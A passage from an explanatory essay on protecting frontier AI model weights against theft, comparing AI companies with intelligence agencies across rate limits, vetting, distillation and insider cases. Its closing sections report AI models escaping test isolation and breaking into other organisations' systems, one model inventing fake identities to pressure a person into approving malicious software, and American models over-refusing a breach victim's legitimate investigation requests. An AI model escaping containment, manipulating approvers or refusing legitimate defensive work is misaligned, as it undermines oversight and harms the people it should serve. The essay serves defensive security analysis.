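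They acknowledge that this works only if the model is much larger than the output that must leave the enclave. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, count a token of text as at most about 17 bits. By a rough calculation from that figure, a company with a 1-megabit-per-second connection could send out more than 8 million 600-token answers a day, which is plenty for its own researchers. But a public service giving a billion such answers a day would send out about 1.2 terabytes, more than half the size of the weights. A connection fast enough for that could carry the whole model out in less than two days.

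The company could compress the answers. Rinberg and colleagues could shrink ordinary chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size because a language model can predict much of what another one writes. If the company then made its speed limit ten times lower, the theft in this example would take about 16 days.

They also tried a much stricter design, in which the strong model only gives yes-or-no answers to a weaker model's questions, and the weaker model writes the reply. Of the problems that the weaker model had first got wrong and a stronger model could solve, it solved 23 to 72 percent on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones after asking ten questions. On the easier tests it did about as well when it answered its own questions, so little of that improvement came from the strong model. Customers who pay for the best model because they have hard problems would probably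 not accept this design.

Anthropic has begun limiting outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its model weights. It described these limits as preliminary when it announced the security measures for its Claude Opus 4 model. It was mainly trying to stop sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, which is a much lower standard than SL5.

### RAND's design for a secure data centre

In August 2026 RAND published its plan for secure data centres for inference (running a trained model). The plan divides the facility into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. If a link can only bring questions in, an attacker can't send weights out through it, even after taking over the computers at both ends. The answers still have to leave by some route, so defenders can concentrate on that one. RAND also wants mathematical proof that the rules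 for passing data between the parts work as intended, and it keeps the equipment simple partly for that reason.

RAND says companies could build these centres now with proven technology. But their restrictions, including limits on physical access, make them unsuitable for many uses, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The plan does not cover training, so a company would need another way to protect a model during that stage.

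### Smaller files and portable drives

Brown and colleagues estimate that attackers could compress a model by 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, cutting the time needed to steal it over the network from months to days. A shorter transfer gives the company less time to notice the theft. The table is based on a 2-terabyte model, a limit of 1 megabit per second and an invented 2 percent chance of detection each day.

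| Compression | File size | Time to send | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 2% |
| 16 times | 125 gigabytes | 12 days | 79% |
| 100 times | 20 gigabytes | 2 days | 96% |

The main tests used small models, so how well the result applies to the largest ones is uncertain, though the researchers found signs that larger models are easier to compress. A company that planned for the highest figure would have to lower its limit to 10 kilobits per second to restore the 185 days. It could then send only about 87,000 uncompressed answers a day, which might be enough for a research team but not for a public service.

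Brown and colleagues also tested hidden marks in the weights that would let a company recognise its model after a theft. The marks took few resources to add and were fairly hard to remove. They would help if the stolen copy turned up, but not if a state ran the model in secret, because the company would never get to examine it.

None of these limits applies to a drive that someone carries out of the building. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and the devices in Martin's house and car held about 25 times as much. The SL5 draft would even require staff to use portable drives for some work, because any transfer too large for the speed limit must travel on encrypted physical media. People moving a model between sites would have a legitimate reason to take terabytes past the guards. Encryption protects the drive only if the thief can't also get the key, so the company should give the drive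 and the key to different people.

The speed limit also fails if the company has overlooked a copy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that the limit has to cover every outgoing connection from every place where the weights are stored. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected companies to move them into data centres.

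### Using a model without reading its weights

An intelligence report is useful only if somebody reads it, so an agency can limit the number of readers but must allow some. Manning could copy diplomatic cables because she could open them. But RAND and Brundage both noted that most uses of a model don't require anyone to read the weights.

Cutting the number of people who can copy the weights from 50 to five greatly reduces the risk from insiders. With the odds that Nevo imagined, the chance that nobody steals the weights rises from about 36 percent to about 90 percent.

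Some work does need direct access to the weights, including training and research into how a model works internally. The SL5 draft would have this work done inside the enclave, with researchers' code brought in so that the weights don't have to leave. Researchers would have to wait while someone tested and approved their code, and a company in a hurry might be tempted to make exceptions.

### A secret in constant use

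The finished tools in the CIA's Gold folder could sit unused until someone needed them, but a commercial model has to stay online. RAND considers this a serious obstacle to isolating the model.

Encryption protects weights in storage, but chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that keep the decrypted data away from the rest of the computer and resist physical tampering. They found that current commercial chips fall short of this, and that the manufacturers don't claim to protect them against physical attack. New security features take years to develop, so work on them has to start before a company needs them.

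In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most in AI security. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data during calculations, ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights ranked eighth. Both were listed as work that still needed doing.

Running a model at many sites raises the risk of theft. Suppose a company has copies at 20 sites, and each has a 99 percent chance of keeping its copy safe for a year. The chance that at least one copy is stolen that year is about 18 percent. An agency with 20 equally secure compartments would be just as likely to lose something, but it would usually lose only one compartment, whereas the company would lose the whole model.

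### How long the weights need to stay secret

An agency may have to protect an informant's name for as long as he lives, but a company may need to protect its weights for much less time because other developers are likely to catch up.

Brundage wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. In July 2026, Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* described the Chinese model Kimi K3 as still behind the best American models, but good enough to cause a panic in Washington. It added that Chinese companies tend to release their weights. If open models are only months behind, a thief who needs a year to steal a closed model may get nothing better than what anyone can download for free.

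Weights are much easier to protect for a shorter period. Even if a top-priority operation had a 50 percent chance of stealing them each year, they would have about a 71 percent chance of staying secure for six months, compared with 25 percent for two years.

As Nevo told 80,000 Hours, a dangerous model stays dangerous after better ones appear. But stealing it adds less danger once anyone can download an open model with the same abilities. Guarding the weights until then gives the world some months to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the model can find. If nobody releases an equally dangerous open model, the company has to keep guarding the old weights after it stops selling access to them.

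A few months could also matter much more than usual if a model can automate AI research, which is the main case the SL5 draft is designed for.

### Methods that fit in a person's memory

A rival may want the company's methods as well as its model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong connection between how valuable an algorithmic insight is and how easy it is to protect. Experts at their workshop said that some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Insights therefore lack the protection that weights get from their large file size.

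A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs chips, data and engineers to apply a stolen insight. That insight can then improve every model the thief builds. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who obtained two years of unpublished advances could reach the same performance with one-eighth of the computing power.

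These insights are much more like an agency's secrets than weights are, because many people have to know them and they appear in documents and everyday messages. Even office chat needs protection. Zvi reports in *AI #192* that testers recently got into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in outside software. The agencies' losses are therefore a better guide to how well a company will protect its methods than to how well it will protect its weights.

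Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that strongly protecting insights would disrupt daily work more than strongly protecting weights, because protecting insights requires restricting what people say and whom they meet. Brundage would leave most research ideas unprotected, and argues that governments can control the hardware needed to use those ideas more easily than the ideas themselves.

### Copying a model through its answers

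A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, through distillation, which means training its own model on the first model's answers. A limit on outgoing data can't prevent this without also limiting the service, because the answers are what the company sells.

Transformer reported that senior US officials have described Chinese companies' distillation of American models as "stealing", but that nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own work. Martindale (2026) writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that companies may be able to stop direct attempts at distillation fairly easily, but that it is much harder to stop someone from buying other people's conversations with a model.

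Security flaws can make distillation cheaper by exposing records of a model's reasoning, which could help a rival train its own model. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported that researchers had used a flaw at OpenAI to move such records from one model to another.

Brown and colleagues note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the originals. Google DeepMind warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that an attacker might gradually recover approximate weights through a model's interface. The company also suggested that a distilled copy might not learn some dangerous abilities, because the original would refuse to demonstrate them.

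A competitor who would accept a weaker model therefore has less reason to steal the weights, because it can use distillation instead. A state that wants the full model, including abilities blocked in the public version, still has to steal the weights. If the company keeps the model internal, outsiders can't collect its answers unless someone leaks them, and the SL5 draft treats those answers as something to protect along with the weights.

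## Whether AI companies are better or worse placed than agencies

Model weights may be easier to guard than an agency's documents, but an AI company has fewer powers to guard them with. It can't run a government background investigation or intercept the messages of people planning to steal the weights. But it can pay engineers far more than a government can, and it can design new data centres around protecting the weights.

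| | US intelligence agency | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Government investigators and official records | Whatever a private employer may lawfully consult |
| Criminal law | Espionage and secrecy offences | Mainly theft of trade secrets |
| Staff | Almost all citizens | Many from abroad |
| Pressure to hurry | Demand for intelligence | Rivals who may release a better model first |
| Systems | Many inherited from earlier decades | New data centres, but a lot of bought-in office software |
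| Pay | Limited by government rules | Limited by what the company can afford |
| Threat intelligence | Collects its own | Depends on what others share |

### Vetting without a government

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would sort all staff into five "Sensitivity Levels", SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to what they can access. It gives the main rules but leaves the full definitions to a separate document.

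| Tier | What the person agrees to | How the company checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) | Confidentiality and monitoring | "Private SF-86" form, criminal checks and account audits; new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | The same | Similar checks |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts and accepting limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also giving notice of travel | Also interviews with the person and with references |
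| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | Also special handling rules and restrictions after leaving | Intensive monitoring; new screening every 13 months |

Only people in SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least one of them must take part whenever two people approve an operation on the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. A company can ask an applicant about contacts with foreign officials, but it has no classified files to check the answer against. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information or new legal powers.

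State law also makes vetting harder. Most leading AI companies have their headquarters in California. An employer there that uses an outside firm's investigative report must describe the inquiry to the person being investigated, get their written permission and let them request a copy, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a job candidate a counterintelligence assessment.

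In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. The memorandum says these partnerships "may" include help with vetting, but doesn't guarantee it. Just Security suggests the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access.

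Government vetting would not be enough either. Manning, Snowden and Ames all had clearances, and most of the offenders Jaros and colleagues studied seem to have decided to take material only after they were hired. However, an AI company might attract a larger share of planted employees than an agency does, and government files would be most useful for finding them.

### Staff from abroad

Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. No company could replace that many people quickly, and China is competing to hire them.

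In April 2026, senators wrote to nine companies to ask how many Chinese nationals they employed and how many of those had privileged access to weights (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026). They also asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models (Senator Banks's office, 2026).

Two months later the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and blocked its own foreign employees from using them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

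Nationality is a crude test of loyalty, since Walker, Ames and Hanssen were all American citizens. But a foreign government may find it easier to pressure someone whose family still lives in that country. Just Security recommends looking at each person's conduct and contacts, such as regular travel to a country or business ties with it. That would be fairer than a ban based on nationality, and it would also cover citizens with the same ties.

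### What companies learn about their attackers

An agency can spy on the intelligence services that target it, while a company usually sees an attack only when it reaches the company's own network.

Governments and companies have begun to share more information, at least about distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have started exchanging details to detect it, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that six China-based firms had used large-scale distillation against American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In November a joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called for more sharing of threat information, but company staff without clearances can't read the report's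 classified annex.

NSPM-11 also offers companies technical support like that given to defence contractors. But defence contractors have lost major secrets too. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, discussed the F-35 fighter in his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He said China stole many of the designs by breaking into less secure companies on the project and using them to reach others.

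### The companies' own losses

Technology companies have lost valuable files to attackers much weaker than a state. In 2022 a loosely organised group called Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft and from Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. Ladish says the group got into Nvidia by tricking people, without using any zero-day exploits.

Google lost AI code to an employee, Linwei Ding, in 2022 and 2023. According to the indictment, he copied data from source files into a note-taking app on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quotes the indictment in his essay series *Situational Awareness* and says Google caught Ding only because he aroused suspicion in other ways, including by starting companies in China. If so, the case resembles the agencies' insider losses, in which no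 alarm for unusual copying is known to have exposed the thief.

OpenAI staff had been raising security concerns since before the company launched ChatGPT in 2022, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. Five people familiar with the matter said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Some employees concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

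In October 2026, federal agents arrested a Saudi national and former OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. No court has yet tested these accusations. If the filing is right, the AI tool made overly wide access more dangerous because it could find the relevant documents for him, whereas Manning had to search for the Reykjavik cable herself.

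An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". The company did find the recorder, but that doesn't show how many other devices it missed or how much an engineer with ordinary access could have copied.

Of these cases, the closest to a theft of weights happened at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October 2026 it reported that hackers had used its internal credentials to enter customer accounts. They reached some customers' confidential data and partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report. On 24 October someone broke into an outside cloud provider that hosts the company's servers. Fireworks AI does not develop leading models, but its customers lost control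 of their files through a supplier, as the victims of SolarWinds did.

None of these accounts describes the theft of a leading company's finished weights, but that is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected one already had. He pointed out that most of the targets on leaked NSA lists had never appeared in public reports of breaches. The investor Marc Andreessen went further and assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night, but the passage that Aschenbrenner quotes contains no evidence.

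### Agents that act like insiders

An AI company's own models are a kind of insider that the agencies in the earlier cases did not have. They work inside the company's network, often with permission to write and run code. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the network as a distinct insider threat. Their draft has no measures designed only for this threat, but many of its defences against people, such as the limit on outgoing data, would also apply to a model.

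In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that a model under test had broken into another organisation's systems. OpenAI's model was supposed to have no internet access but reportedly escaped through a previously unknown security flaw, according to a letter to the Speaker of the House published by Representative Casar's office (2026).

The incidents had different causes. The Next Web reported that all three companies had used the same testing firm, Irregular, whose test environments stayed connected to the internet. Irregular said that the Meta and Anthropic incidents resulted from a setup mistake, not an escape. Those two cases are therefore evidence of careless isolation, while OpenAI's suggests that a model can sometimes defeat isolation that people intended to work. Because the companies shared a supplier, one weakness affected several of them, much as the CIA's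 shared website design had exposed many informants.

The two-person rule, which requires a second person's approval, is less useful if a model can wear that person down or deceive them. While the UK AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5, the model invented fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic said it was very difficult to turn the model away from the attack once it had begun.

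None of these agents is publicly reported to have taken its developer's weights. The companies disclosed the incidents themselves, which makes them more open than the CIA was about its websites. But it also means that outsiders know only about the incidents that a company noticed and chose to report.

### What the companies are doing now

In August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the SL5 draft, though the draft says contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The founder of the SL5 Task Force is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies, according to MATS, a research training programme.

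Helping to write a standard or test a prototype is much easier than running a company under that standard. The nearest practical target is SL3, two levels lower. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 security controls against 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months.

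SL3 is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, not the operations of leading states, but meeting it would still be a considerable achievement. Manning, Snowden, Schulte and Williams all seem to have been insiders acting alone, so a company that really met SL3 should be able to stop people like them, which the NSA and CIA could not do.

Companies will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety. In September, OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of concerns that it might act without authorisation. But a company can see such behaviour in its own tests, which would not reveal a quiet theft of the model's weights.

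### Aschenbrenner, Ladish and the cost of secrecy

Aschenbrenner argues that only a government can protect the most powerful future models from a state that makes stealing them its top priority. He cites an unnamed security expert's estimate that China would probably succeed even against a private company that made an all-out effort to protect them. On this view, getting the chance of theft below 10 percent would require something close to a government project. He wants isolated data centres with military-grade protection, researchers working in secure rooms, and constant testing by the NSA or a similar body.

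His argument depends partly on powers that governments have and companies lack, such as intensive vetting and the threat of prison. The difference in the threat of prison is smaller than he suggests. Williams was sentenced to 87 months for stealing a private company's trade secrets, while Pho was sentenced to 66 months for keeping NSA material. A government can still investigate more thoroughly than a company can, and it can place armed guards around a data centre.

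Ladish agrees that companies won't reach SL5 without heavy government involvement, but he calls the problem "quite solvable". Much of the necessary engineering already exists, and he thinks making AI systems safe is harder because it requires new science. In February 2024 he guessed that most leading companies were between SL2 and SL3. He thought SL5 might take a third of an AI company's budget and cited RAND's estimate of up to five years of research. Five years from then would be early 2029, close to the SL5 Task Force's target.

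He would not leave the job to government alone. Governments have the best attackers, he argues, but most of the best defenders work for technology companies, which can pay them more and understand AI systems better. A government could test a company's defences in ways that hired testers legally can't, for example by planting a spy on its staff. He also worries about a government gaining sole control of a technology this powerful, and he admits he has no clear plan for the partnership he wants.

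The agencies' record supports Ladish on this point. Government control did not make the NSA finish its reforms or the CIA monitor DevLAN. A government project could give an AI company better vetting and intelligence and still leave known weaknesses unfixed for years.

Critics of stricter security say it would slow research and drive people away. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. Some of Aschenbrenner's proposals, such as regular integrity tests and less freedom to leave, would be hard to impose on researchers a rival would hire. He replies that quantitative trading firms keep their secrets and stay ahead, even though someone could explain those secrets in an hour. But those firms are mainly hiding from competitors rather than from a state with a billion dollars to spend.

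Aschenbrenner also argues that the United States would be better off with 90 percent of its research speed and its secrets intact than with full speed and everything stolen. That is true if theft is otherwise certain, but the answer can change if it isn't. If a theft would wipe out a year's lead and security measures slow research by 10 percent, the better choice depends on how likely the theft is.

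| Chance of theft without the measures | Chance with them | Average lead kept without them | Average lead kept with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 6 months | 8.6 months |
| 10% | 5% | 10.8 months | 10.3 months |

The measures are worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. If they halved the speed of research, even perfect protection would be worthwhile only if the chance of theft exceeded 50 percent. People who disagree about whether security slows research too much may therefore be disagreeing about how likely a theft is.

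A single company faces a worse trade-off than the country does. If it slows down and its American rivals don't, it may lose its lead to them whether or not anyone steals its weights. Aschenbrenner and Ladish call this a tragedy of the commons. A rule that applied to every company would remove much of the disadvantage, but it would not help against foreign competitors.

### AI that finds software flaws

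OpenAI's model reportedly found a previously unknown flaw in an environment meant to contain it. An attacker with a similar model could look for flaws in the systems that guard a company's weights. Ladish noted that states spend millions of dollars developing zero-day exploits and use them sparingly, because each use risks exposing the flaw. If AI makes these exploits cheap, attackers can use them more often and against more targets.

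Defenders can run the same search first and fix what they find. Suppose a network has 100 unknown flaws and the company uses AI to find and fix 95. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each of the other five, the chance of finding at least one is about 41 percent. If a better model raises the chance for each flaw to 50 percent, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 97 percent. The company can lower the attacker's odds by running less software near the weights, as the SL5 draft requires in weight enclaves. If only one flaw remained, the attacker's chance of finding it would be 10 percent, or 50 percent with the better model.

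The calculation may be too pessimistic when both sides use the same model, because the attacker's copy will tend to miss the same flaws as the defender's. It may also be too optimistic, because attackers can write code designed to fool an AI reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues say that nobody can yet reliably detect such code when a sophisticated attacker writes it.

A leading AI company has an advantage over an intelligence agency because it can use its newest model on its own systems before anyone else has access. NSPM-11 directed US agencies to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to their staff, which implies that the agencies were behind.

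Other defenders may not be able to use the best models. After OpenAI's model broke into another company, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused too many of its requests, according to a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). A developer can avoid this problem by switching off its own model's refusals. But the models in the summer's incidents also had their safeguards switched off, so a developer that does this needs a secure environment to contain the model.
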